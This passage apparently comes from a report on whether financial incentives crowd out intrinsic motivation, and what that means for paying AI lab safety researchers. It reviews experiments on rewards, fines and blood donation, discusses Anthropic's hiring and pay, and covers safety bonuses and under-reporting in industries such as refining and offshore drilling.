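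This is a general problem in psychology. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated published experiments with larger samples, only about 36% of the results replicated.

Esteves-Sorenson and Broce also found that earlier researchers could report how long people worked, how much they produced or how fast they worked, but that none of the tests reported all three. Suppose that, after the payments end, a previously paid person solves ten puzzles in 20 minutes and a person who was never paid solves ten in 30 minutes. The time spent suggests a loss of interest, the number of puzzles suggests no effect, and the speed suggests an improvement. This criticism applies mainly to claims about performance, because time spent on a voluntary activity is a reasonable measure of interest.

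They then ran their own experiment, which Madrian describes in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. They recruited volunteers to taste and rate cookies, offering only more cookies at the end in return. The volunteers thought they were helping with market research. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups, and each group did two sessions. One group was never paid. Another learned at the start of the first session that they would get 75 cents per cookie, and at the start of the second that the payments had ended. The third group knew from the beginning that only the first session would be paid.

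While they were being paid, people who didn't know the payments would end rated 62% more cookies than the unpaid group and worked 29% faster. In the second session they still rated slightly more cookies and worked faster. They spent a little less time on the task, but the difference was not statistically significant. Payment did not harm performance in the third group either.

The researchers found signs that people who unexpectedly lost their pay wrote sloppier evaluations, and they suspect disappointment was the cause. Many earlier experiments also withdrew payment without warning, so some of what looked like crowding out may have been the same reaction. An AI lab testing a safety bonus could reduce this risk by announcing the end date at the start.

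This experiment is strong evidence against the idea that payment reliably makes people less productive at enjoyable tasks. It is weaker evidence about whether payment reduces their interest, because the volunteers had a job to do in a scheduled session, whereas Deci's students had eight minutes to do as they liked.

Large, preregistered replications of Deci's puzzle experiment and the nursery school experiment would help. Researchers preregister a study by committing to their measures and analysis before they see the data, so they can't pick whichever measure gives the most interesting result. No such replication of either experiment appears to have been published between 2023 and 2026.

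### Does money improve performance?

Employers often care more about results than enjoyment. Weibel, Rost and Osterloh (2010) pooled experiments on performance and found that financial incentives made people do worse at interesting tasks. Psychologists often cite this as evidence that crowding out can outweigh the price effect.

The result depends on which tasks are classed as interesting, and outsiders made that judgment, not the participants. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, object that such ratings are a poor substitute for asking participants about their own motivation. Two safety researchers, for example, may differ widely in how interesting they find reading a thousand model outputs.

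Cerasoli and colleagues instead examined how well people's intrinsic motivation predicted their performance, using 183 samples from schools, workplaces and physical activities, with 212,468 people in total. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.45, which they describe as medium to strong. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not there were incentives.

They also found that intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted the quantity. They argue that this is because high-quality work tends to be more complex and require more personal investment. If the same is true of safety work, a bonus might increase the number of tests researchers run without improving their judgement about what the results mean.

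Intrinsic motivation predicted performance less well when incentives depended directly on performance. Cerasoli and colleagues compare this to crowding out, but it could happen without anyone losing motivation. For example, an enthusiastic researcher might write ten hazard reports a month and an indifferent one two. If the company starts paying for each report, they might write twelve and eleven. Enthusiasm would then hardly predict output, because the indifferent researcher would have a financial reason to write reports.

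These are also mostly correlations. People may enjoy work because they are good at it, as Cerasoli and colleagues acknowledge, so making work more enjoyable might not improve performance as much as the correlations suggest.

A meta-analysis of mainly psychological research by Kim and colleagues (2022) found that incentives improved performance. About 83% of its estimates came from laboratories. Another meta-analysis, *Evidence for the Beneficial Effect of Reward on Working Memory* (2024), found that rewards improved short-term memory performance across 51 studies with 1,711 participants in total, although money helped less than other rewards. Laboratory tasks like these are short and participants have few distractions, which may make it easier for a reward to increase effort.

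### Correcting for publication bias

The working paper *Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) combines 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies, covering school grades, charitable behaviour, games and work. In economics, most experiments on this question take place in the field.

They converted each estimate to a partial correlation, using the formula

    t / √(t² + df)

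Here t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, and df is roughly the number of observations. A just-significant result (t = 2) gives a correlation of 0.2 when df is 96, but only 0.02 when df is 9,996. An effect therefore has to be much larger to reach significance in a small study than in a big one.

This makes publication bias visible. Without it, small studies should miss the true effect in both directions about equally often. If researchers discard disappointing results, the small studies that remain will show larger effects than the big ones. Cala and colleagues fitted a line through the estimates to measure this pattern. In the version that gives precise estimates the most weight, it is

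    reported effect = 0.014 + 0.879 × standard error

A very imprecise estimate, with a standard error of 0.1, would on average show an effect of about 0.10, while one with a standard error of 0.01 would show about 0.02. The corrected effect is 0.014, which is the line's prediction for a study with a standard error of zero. Most of the other methods gave about 0.02, compared with a simple average of 0.046 before correction.

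The line alone can't prove that anyone withheld results, since small studies may differ from large ones in other ways. But Cala and colleagues also found that, suspiciously, 29 positive estimates fell just above the usual threshold for statistical significance and only 4 just below. One of their models implies that significant positive estimates were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

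They then adjusted for differences between the studies and estimated the effect in different settings.

| Setting or measure | Corrected partial correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | 0.072 | 0.004 to 0.141 |
| Field experiments | −0.009 | −0.080 to 0.063 |
| Performance at work | 0.030 | −0.038 to 0.098 |
| Employees as participants | 0.010 | −0.056 to 0.077 |
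| Charitable behaviour | −0.022 | −0.090 to 0.046 |
| Quantitative measures | −0.007 | −0.068 to 0.054 |
| Qualitative measures | 0.052 | −0.013 to 0.117 |
| Individual rewards | 0.001 | −0.067 to 0.069 |
| Group rewards | 0.049 | −0.019 to 0.117 |

Only the interval for laboratory experiments excludes zero. If half the participants get the incentive, a partial correlation of 0.072 roughly equals a d of 0.14, which is a small effect. The estimates for quantitative and qualitative measures do not support the idea that incentives mainly increase quantity, although the intervals are too wide to rule it out.

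These results are a problem for economists who expect incentives to work. In 2022, the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, a professional body for human resources, said research showed a strong positive relationship between financial incentives and individual performance. Cala and colleagues cite this statement as an example of confidence that the evidence doesn't justify.

The results don't fit crowding out very well either. If crowding out had cancelled the price effect, incentives should have worked noticeably better for dull tasks than for interesting ones, and they did not. Cala and colleagues suggest that some participants may have enjoyed tasks that researchers classified as dull, or that thinking about the money may have distracted people from the work. Larger rewards also did not produce larger effects. This seems to contradict the idea that a large enough reward can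 overcome crowding out, but researchers may have offered more money for harder tasks.

Some incentives may work even though the average effect is close to zero. The 44 studies range from exam prizes to incentives for blood donation, and a few large successes among many failures may barely raise the average. A partial correlation, which measures how strongly incentives are associated with performance, can also be small even when the practical benefit is worthwhile, if performance varies a lot for other reasons. Only 113 of the 1,568 estimates came from studies whose participants were all employees.

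The correction also matters for the older dispute because, according to Cala and colleagues, none of the psychology meta-analyses they reviewed corrected for publication bias. Economists may have been reluctant to publish evidence that incentives fail, and psychologists studying crowding out may have been reluctant to publish evidence that rewards are harmless. If so, the effects of about −0.4 on free-choice time are probably overstated, but it is hard to say by how much without a similar correction.

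### From puzzles to safety research

Many participants in the psychology experiments were young children, according to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (2013), and the tasks were nearly always simple. Applying the results to an AI lab requires assuming that a salaried professional reacts to a bonus much as a student reacts to unexpectedly getting a few dollars for a game.

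One reason to doubt this is that many jobs aren't enjoyable to begin with, as Cerasoli and colleagues point out. In one survey they cite, 550 employees ranked good wages as their most important motivator and interesting work fifth. Safety researchers may value their work unusually highly, but they still expect to be paid for it, so a bonus is less likely to change how they see their job than a first payment was to change how Deci's students saw a puzzle.

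Lehtivuori also combined 42 samples of workers and found no overall relationship between rewards and intrinsic motivation. People with higher base salaries reported slightly more intrinsic motivation, as did those who received more praise (a correlation of 0.19 for both). The average correlation for performance pay was close to zero, but results varied widely. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10) where employees experienced the pay as more controlling than informative, as Deci's theory predicts.

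These workplace studies were observational, so they can't show cause and effect. Better-paid jobs may be more interesting, and people who already dislike their work may be quicker to see a bonus as a means of control. The studies also asked people about their motivation at work, often while the rewards were still on offer, whereas the laboratory experiments measured interest in one task after the reward had ended. Staff surveys taken while a bonus is on offer could therefore miss damage that appears only after it ends.

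Enjoyment may also be the wrong motive to study, because safety staff may act mainly out of moral commitment. Warneken and Tomasello (2008) came closer to studying this kind of motivation in an experiment with toddlers of about 20 months. The toddlers almost always tried to help an adult who had dropped something or could not reach it. The researchers gave some of them a toy for helping, praised others and did not respond to the rest. Those who had received a toy were later less likely to help than those in the other groups.

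The result suggests that rewards can weaken a wish to help as well as an interest in puzzles. But an adult may report a flaw in a model because it could harm strangers or because preventing that harm is a professional duty. Toddlers don't have these reasons, and the adult still has them after a bonus ends.

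## Field experiments on paying for good deeds and hiring for a mission

Since the late 1990s, economists have tested payments and fines on people whose choices affect others, including parents, charity collectors and blood donors. Many of these people did not know they were part of a study. Other experiments have varied how employers advertise jobs, to test whether higher pay attracts people who care less about the work. An AI lab has to consider how pay affects both behavior and recruitment, because it decides how to pay its current safety staff and whom to hire next.

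### A fine for late parents

The best-known of these experiments used a penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay when parents came late, but the parents' contract mentioned no penalty. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (just under $3) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. By comparison, a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

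| Period | Late arrivals per week, centres with a fine | Late arrivals per week, centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first is that parents had been careful because they didn't know what the centre would do if they were late too often, and it might have excluded their child. The fine led them to believe that a small charge was the worst they would face, and they still believed this after it ended. The second is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour and tried not to abuse it. Once the centre charged for that time, they felt free to buy as much as they liked, and they still saw it as something to buy after the fine was removed.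 The data fit both explanations, but only the second involves a loss of moral motivation.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up at ten centres, recorded how often each family was late. Late arrivals again rose when the fine began, and rose further after it ended. The increase was larger among families that had often been late before the fine. If the fine worked mainly by removing people's scruples, one might have expected the most punctual families to change the most.

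An AI lab could make the same mistake with a small penalty. Suppose it takes $500 from a team's budget whenever the team skips a safety evaluation. Teams that had feared losing their launch date would now know that skipping costs $500, and teams that ran evaluations out of duty might feel that paying settles the matter. The lab could avoid the first problem by stating that it will stop the launch if a team keeps skipping evaluations. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have made parents punctual.

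### Very small payments

Rewards can also be too small. On certain days each year, Israeli high-school students go door to door in pairs to collect money for a charity. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, divided 90 pairs into three groups. They told all the students that the cause was important and that everyone would learn how much each pair had collected. They also promised one group 1% of what it collected and another 10%.

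| Payment | Average collected (shekels) | Pairs that collected nothing | Average for the ten best pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 3 of 30 | 439 |
| 1% | 154 | 9 of 30 | 316 |
| 10% | 219 | 2 of 30 | 408 |

The pairs who were offered 1% collected about a third less than the unpaid pairs. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Much of the gap came from pairs who hardly tried. Among pairs who collected at least 100 shekels, the averages did not differ significantly: 282 without pay, 247 with 1% and 269 with 10%. But even the ten best pairs in the 1% group collected much less than the ten best unpaid pairs, so the pairs who hardly tried can't explain the whole gap.

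The 1% payment came to about two shekels for a typical pair to share. That was too little to justify an afternoon of walking, but it may have been enough to make a good deed look like a badly paid job. Bénabou and Tirole's reputation model predicts this kind of drop at small payments, especially when other people are watching. The 10% payment reversed most of the drop, but students who received it didn't collect more than unpaid students.

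The researchers found a similar pattern when 160 university students answered 50 questions from an aptitude test. Students who were offered no bonus averaged 28.4 correct answers. A bonus of a tenth of a shekel per correct answer reduced the average to 23.1, while one shekel raised it to 34.7. Raising the bonus to three shekels made no further difference.

They then asked 53 other students to play the employer, who would earn one shekel for each correct answer and could choose to pass on a tenth of it. Forty-six chose to pay, though the results suggest that this would have got them fewer correct answers than paying nothing. Managers at an AI lab could easily make the same error by offering a $20 voucher for each hazard report. Gneezy and Rustichini's published paper, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), reports the same general finding, that larger payments worked better than small ones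 but some payments did worse than none.

### Blood donors

Economists argued about Titmuss's claims for more than 30 years before anyone tested them with an experiment on blood donation. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Mellström and Johannesson invited students in Gothenburg, Sweden, to take the health examination that new donors must complete. After a nurse talked to the students about giving blood, the researchers sent them at random to one of three rooms. They offered no payment in the first room, 50 kronor (about $7) in the second, and a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity in the third.

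Without payment, 43% of the students agreed to the examination, compared with 33% of those offered money and 44% of those given the charity option. The study had only 262 students, about 87 in each group, so the effect of the payment could plausibly be anything from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of 4.

The results were clearer for women, of whom 52% agreed without payment, 30% for money and 53% with the charity option. About a third of the men agreed in each group. Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to compare the sexes and warn that the sample was too small for it, though people often cite the result as proof that payment deters women. Researchers who divide their results into enough subgroups will usually find a striking difference somewhere.

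In the group offered the charity option, 29 of the 39 students who agreed gave the money away. Students offered only cash could also have donated it afterwards, so the two offers were nearly identical in material terms. But the charity option let people show on the spot that they weren't doing it for the money. This fits the reputation model better than the idea that payment destroys the wish to help. A lab that pays staff for reports could offer the same choice at no extra cost.

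Mellström and Johannesson left out 98 students who had given blood in the previous five years, so their experiment is evidence about recruiting new donors. Safety staff are more like the excluded students, since they already do the work.

Far larger studies of American Red Cross blood drives found that rewards increased donations. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) used data from nearly 14,000 drives and a field experiment, and found that more valuable rewards increased donations more. The proportion of donors who were ineligible did not rise, although Titmuss had feared that payment would attract unsuitable donors.

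A substantial part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive that offered no reward. If a rewarded drive gains 20 donors and the drives nearby lose 8, the net gain is 12. People also changed the date of their donation to get a reward. A bonus for reporting flaws in one AI model could likewise draw staff away from work on other models.

The scheme's design probably mattered too. IZA World of Labor notes that the Red Cross typically gave small items to everyone who turned up, including people it turned away, so nobody had to lie about an illness to get one. Donors may also see a T-shirt as a thank-you but cash as a wage.

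The evidence on how rewards affect later donations is mixed. According to IZA World of Labor, donors gave no less after the rewards ended than before they began. But *Rewarding Altruism?*, an earlier paper on the Red Cross experiment by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, found that people who had received a surprise reward were less likely to donate later than people who had received nothing. This conflicts with cognitive evaluation theory and the laboratory experiments, which both suggest that surprise rewards are harmless. One possible reason is that donors who receive one gift card learn to wait for the next. AI labs should be careful about assuming that unannounced bonuses are safe.

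Italy offers a much bigger reward, a paid day off work for each donation. In *Time for Blood*, Lacetera and Macis (2012) looked at membership of the country's blood donors' association in the years around the law that introduced the day off, and found no fall in the number of donors. Some altruists could still have left and other people replaced them. The scheme may also have been poor value, since the government paid for days off even for people who would have given blood anyway.

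Teachers are a closer comparison for salaried safety staff. IZA World of Labor describes an experiment at informal education centres in rural India in which teachers who were monitored and paid for attendance missed fewer days, and the improvement continued after the scheme ended. Because the scheme combined monitoring with money, it is hard to tell which the teachers responded to. Attendance is also much easier to check than the quality of a safety evaluation.

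### Conservation payments and capped rewards

Governments and charities sometimes pay people to protect forests, fisheries or farmland. Critics worry that landowners will stop caring for the land when the payments end. Researchers have tested this by running simple games with farmers and other people who depend on natural resources. Players choose how much to conserve, first with or without a payment, and then again after the payments end.

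*Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments on paying people to conserve, covering 44,540 decisions by 2,894 participants. On average, payments increased conservation while they lasted, and people did not conserve less once the payments ended. Payments worked better where conservation benefited local people than where it benefited others, but the after-effects were similar in both settings.

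This is useful evidence against the idea that payment usually causes lasting damage. But as Vorlaufer and colleagues acknowledge, people's choices in a short game may differ from how they treat their own land over ten years. An average effect of zero may also hide losses among particular kinds of people.

A recent experiment in Senegal found such losses. In *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025) gave 2,058 people in rural areas real money and asked how much they wanted to donate to a public good. Each person chose twice, in random order. In one version they earned a private benefit for donating, up to a fixed threshold, and in the other they earned nothing.

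A payment threshold helps separate crowding out from the price effect. A blood service might pay donors only for their first donation of the year. Someone who already gives three times a year gets the money either way, so the payment gives them no financial reason to change how often they give. If they cut back to two, it's most likely because giving now means less to them.

In Senegal, people who gave more than the threshold when there was no incentive gave 13% less in the version with one. The drop was largest among the most generous people and among those with more wealth and education.

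Some of the people selected for giving a lot in one game will have given unusually much that time and would give less in any other game. Lancker and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation for the drop, since it should affect both orders equally, and the drop was much larger when the incentive came second. People may also give less the second time someone asks, which would contribute to the difference between the orders. There was little sign of lasting harm when the incentive came first and then disappeared.

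If the result carries over to AI labs, it matters more for them than most other findings in this literature. Suppose a lab pays for the first three hazard reports that each person files in a quarter. A researcher who files ten out of conscience would get the same bonus for filing three. If her reports fell by 13%, the lab would lose one or two of them despite paying her the bonus. If the bonus also persuaded a few indifferent colleagues to file reports, the loss would not show in the total. Lancker and colleagues advise caution about introducing payments where people already contribute voluntarily, as they do on many safety teams.

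### Why surveys find more crowding out than field studies

In one well-known survey, people became less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when researchers offered compensation. IZA World of Labor points out that most negative findings on rewards for good deeds rely on stated preferences, as this one does, or on people who know they are being studied, while most positive findings rely on what people actually did.

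Surveys and field studies may differ for several reasons. It is easy to tell an interviewer that money would not sway you, and most people would like to believe it. When a blood drive offers a gift card, the same people have to turn down something they want if they are to prove it. Surveys also tend to describe unfamiliar schemes, often with cash, whereas most of the field studies tested small gifts that donors already knew about. Some of the difference could therefore come from the rewards rather than the method.

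There are exceptions in both directions. The Haifa parents and the charity collectors changed their real behaviour. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people online and asked how they would respond. The fine reduced their expected lateness, and their moral attitudes to lateness didn't shift as the original explanation would suggest. The survey therefore found less crowding out than the field study.

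An AI lab that asks its researchers whether a bonus would devalue their work should therefore expect them to overstate that risk. But it would be wrong to dismiss their answers altogether, because a safety researcher's colleagues may know exactly what she earns for each report. Her wish to look good could then affect her daily work as well as her survey answers.

### Job advertisements and who applies

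Three large field experiments in developing countries varied recruitment advertisements to test how pay and career prospects affect who applies for work with a social purpose.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied a Mexican government programme that was hiring people to work in poor areas. Different recruitment sites advertised different salaries. The higher salary attracted applicants who were more able and no less inclined towards public service. They were also more likely to accept a job offer. The experiment concerned recruitment, so it doesn't show how well the people hired later did the work.

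Deserranno (2019) found nearly the opposite in Uganda, where an organisation was recruiting villagers for a new role as health promoters. Advertisements that suggested higher earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged the people who most wanted to help others. Recruits with that motivation stayed longest and performed best.

Ashraf and colleagues (2020) worked on a national drive to recruit health workers in Zambia. Some advertisements stressed career prospects and others stressed service to the community. The career message attracted some less public-spirited applicants, but they were mostly weak candidates with little chance of being chosen. The strong candidates it attracted cared as much about helping as those who answered the community message, and they did the job better once hired.

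The results in Mexico and Uganda may differ because of what applicants already knew about the jobs. Nobody in the Ugandan villages had seen a health promoter before, so people used the pay to guess what the job was like, and high earnings made it look like a business opportunity. This is close to the inference in Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 model. People can learn less about the work from a government salary like the one in Mexico. The Zambian result suggests that employers should also look at whom they hire, because a worse average among applicants does no harm if the selection process screens out the unsuitable ones.

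These were modestly paid jobs in villages and small towns, whereas a frontier AI lab pays its engineers hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. People everywhere probably use pay as a clue to what a job involves, but it is much less certain that the numbers of committed and uncommitted applicants would respond the same way at such different pay levels.

### Money and mission at Anthropic

Anthropic is the AI lab where this problem has attracted the most attention. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to an anonymous source in the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). The Next Web noted the awkward fact that Anthropic pays the highest salaries in the industry. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that the company advertised base salaries of $320,000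 to $405,000 for staff software engineers in August 2026.

Anthropic has also grown quickly. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. When it listed its shares in November 2026, it had 5,300 employees, a figure from Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety first.

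Five people are a small sample, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed. Growth could also have changed the culture regardless of high pay. The company had more than 500 vacancies in August, including about 90 in sales and a little over 60 in AI research and engineering. A company that needs that many salespeople can't recruit only from the small community of people who worry about AI.

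Anthropic tries to select for commitment with a culture interview that every candidate has to pass. Mills reports that a nominated employee conducts it, using suggested questions. Interviewers ask about a moral dilemma the candidate has faced. One candidate recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Others remembered a more general question about giving up revenue for safety. Two former employees said the question about the shares was not always asked, although posts on an anonymous workplace site suggest that candidates were already getting it in 2025.

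One person wrote on that site that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy if the shares became worthless, and that the interviewer did not seem to like it. A basic weakness of the question is that it asks people to predict how they would feel about losing money, in front of someone who can give them a very well-paid job. A committed but candid candidate may therefore give a less welcome answer than an ambitious one who has prepared.

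Bloomberg reported that applicants spend an average of $4,600 on private interview coaching. The founder of one coaching company told Bloomberg that a few thousand dollars is a sensible investment if it raises your salary by $200,000. Paying for coaching doesn't prove that an applicant is there for the money, since a committed person may also be nervous about a difficult interview. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* describes up to five rounds of interviews and tests, and much of the coaching may be for the technical ones. Still, higher pay gives applicants more reason to learn to sound committed.

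Anthropic also refuses to negotiate pay. This could help a little, because nobody gains by bargaining hard and employees have less reason to read a personal message into an offer on standard terms. But it does nothing to discourage people who are attracted by the standard terms themselves.

Some evidence, however, fits the idea that a shared mission can replace some pay, as in Besley and Ghatak's model. In 2025, when Meta was reportedly offering AI researchers packages of up to $100 million, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that many of his employees had turned Meta down and that he would not match the offers to keep people. Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, also reported that Anthropic kept more of its staff than Meta, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Owning shares in a company whose value is rising fast could also explain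 why employees stayed.

Amodei has written that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. If he is right, a lab's behavior may do more to attract committed people than its interview questions.

### How much a screening interview can achieve

A culture interview works less well when the mix of applicants changes. In a hypothetical example, an interview passes 80% of mission-driven applicants and 20% of everyone else. If 100 of each apply to a lab, 80 mission-driven applicants and 20 others pass, so 80% of those who pass are mission-driven.

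Now suppose the lab becomes famous and its pay rises. It still gets 100 mission-driven applicants, but also 900 others. Of these, 80 mission-driven applicants and 180 others pass the same interview, so only 31% of the successful candidates are mission-driven. The interviewers are as careful as before, and the existing staff are unchanged.

| Situation | Mission-driven people who pass | Others who pass | Mission-driven share |
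|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mission-driven applicants, 100 others | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 100 mission-driven, 900 others | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| The same, but coaching doubles the others' pass rate to 40% | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| The same without coaching, plus a second, independent interview | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Lower pay: 60 mission-driven, 300 others | 48 | 60 | 44% |

Getting back to 80% with 900 other applicants would require an interview that passes only about 20 of them, or just over 2%. Hardly any interview is that accurate. A second interview helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's, but they are unlikely to be if it asks similar questions and candidates have rehearsed the answers. Evidence of what people have done would be harder to fake. For example, a lab could ask whether an applicant has ever delayed a project over a safety concern, and check with former colleagues.

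Lowering pay is the most obvious alternative. In the example, it raises the mission-driven share from 31% to 44% but reduces the number of mission-driven people who pass from 80 to 48. Some of the missing 32 will have children or debts, or will have gone to a rival that offered twice as much for similar work. They may include the best researchers, who tend to have the best options elsewhere.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many people the lab needs. If it has 100 vacancies and chooses at random among those who pass, lower pay gives it 44 mission-driven recruits instead of 31. But it would fill those posts from 108 candidates instead of 260, leaving almost no room to choose the most able.

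## Safety bonuses: records from hazardous industries and technology companies

Even a lab that hires carefully must decide how to pay its staff. One option is a safety bonus, which factories and refineries were already using two decades ago. Boeing and Microsoft also changed their bonuses in 2024, after a safety failure at Boeing and security failures at Microsoft. Almost nobody has measured how such bonuses affect intrinsic motivation. The records are more useful for showing how people who are paid for good safety numbers can improve the numbers without improving safety.

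### Paying for results and paying for actions

A safety bonus can reward a result, usually a low number of recorded injuries, or an action, such as inspecting equipment or reporting a hazard. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, calls these rate-based and behaviour-based schemes in its review of both, *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012). A rate-based scheme might pay workers $100 each for a year without a reported injury. A behaviour-based scheme might give a gift card to someone who points out a dangerous machine.

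GAO estimated from a survey that 22% of American manufacturers had rate-based schemes in 2010 and 14% had behaviour-based ones. Pressure from customers may explain some of the rate-based schemes. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose potential customers had asked about their injury rates had a rate-based scheme, compared with 13% of those that had not been asked.

A rate-based scheme pays people not to report injuries, so it can lead to under-reporting even if it doesn't crowd out their own motivation to work safely. If each member of a team of 20 will get $100 provided nobody reports an injury, a worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $100 and costs her colleagues another $1,900. Experts told GAO that under-reporting was most likely when injuries were minor or easy to hide, rewards were large, and one report would cost the whole team its bonus.

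BP's Texas City refinery tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. In March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. An independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The bonuses also gave them a financial reason to say nothing, but the panel's finding doesn't show that the bonuses kept anyone from reporting.

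The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, prefers rewards for actions that promote safety. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists some of its suggestions, including T-shirts for safety committee members and modest rewards for ideas for making the workplace safer. One OSHA programme exempts employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections but bars them from running schemes that reward low injury rates.

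### What the studies found

GAO found only six studies from 2001 to 2011 that tested safety incentives in American workplaces. Three reported fewer injuries, and three found no effect or were inconclusive. Only one, by Hinze (2002), reported separate results for behaviour-based and rate-based rewards. Injury rates were lower with behaviour-based rewards, while rate-based rewards made no difference. In another of the six, by Gangwar and Goodrum (2005), the reduction in injuries didn't last.

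Two of the six studies looked at reporting, and neither found that incentives reduced it. Brown and colleagues (2005) asked nurses in two states how often people reported injuries where they worked, and found no difference in their answers under rate-based schemes. Lauver and Lester (2007) found no effect from behaviour-based schemes. Both studies relied on what workers believed or remembered about reporting, which may differ from what people did. The concern about under-reporting was therefore based more on expert opinion and common sense than on published data.

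GAO found more research on safety culture. Of 21 studies, 16 linked a good culture with safer behaviour, fewer injuries or more reporting. Three of the four studies of reporting found more of it where the culture was good. Many of the 21 relied on unrepresentative samples or workers' memories, so they don't prove that culture was the cause. But GAO concluded from them that how employers manage safety influences workers more than any single scheme does.

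Later research has added little. A 2022 review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, included only two studies of economic incentives, one in transport and one in farming, and rated the evidence as limited. In health care, Indonesian nurses interviewed for *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting* said that hospitals should pay more to encourage incident reports. The paper also cites a randomised experiment in which incentives affected motivation to report only in the short term.

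### Fewer accidents or fewer reports

Injury statistics depend on workers' willingness to report, as the review *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* points out. A fall in recorded injuries can therefore reflect either fewer injuries or less reporting. Suppose a factory has 10 serious accidents and 100 minor ones a year. Workers report every serious accident but only half of the minor ones, so the factory records 60. It then introduces a bonus for low injury numbers.

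| Situation | Serious accidents | Minor accidents | Minor accidents reported | Total recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 10 | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| The factory becomes safer | 8 | 80 | 40 | 48 |
| Workers report less | 10 | 100 | 38 | 48 |

The manager sees a 20% improvement in either case. The difference shows up only in serious accidents, which people can't easily hide. But at one factory, a change from 10 to 8 could easily be due to chance, so researchers need data from many workplaces.

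In the farming study in the 2022 review, injury claims fell under an insurance scheme with a financial incentive, but claims for injuries that caused at least 30 days of disability did not. Minor injuries are easier to hide than serious ones, so the reviewers considered the pattern consistent with some under-reporting. A scheme that prevented only minor injuries would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove under-reporting.

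Morantz and Mas (2008), whose work GAO summarises, also found that drug tests after accidents at a large retail chain appeared to discourage workers from reporting minor injuries that were easy to hide.

Researchers can also compare the official count with a second source. In 2016, the on-site clinic at a Korean semiconductor company was managing 445 people with severe muscle or joint pain, but *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* reports that a survey of the workforce found far more. Medical records would be a better check, but experts told GAO that researchers seldom have access to them.

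A gap between two sources doesn't show what caused it, because employers hide injuries too. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* reports that many Korean workplaces avoid reporting injuries to escape penalties and keep insurance costs down. To isolate the effect of a bonus, researchers would have to measure the gap before and after its introduction, preferably at some sites with the bonus and some without.

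### Transocean after the Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean drilling rig, killed 11 people, including nine of the company's employees. Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011), an amended annual filing, describes how the company calculated its executives' bonuses for that year. Safety counted for 25%, cash flow for 50%, the cost of new rigs for 10%, and introducing a new business software system for 15%.

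The safety part had two equal components. One was the number of recorded injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, which covered anything that needed more than minor first aid. The other was a "potential severity" rate. Site managers scored each incident from 1 point, if it might have needed minor first aid, to 30, if it might have killed someone. The company then reviewed the scores.

| Year | Recorded injury rate | Potential severity rate | Employee deaths |
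|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 43.5 | 2 |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 |

The company recalculated the 2008 severity rate in the table using its later method. Both rates improved every year while deaths rose from two to nine.

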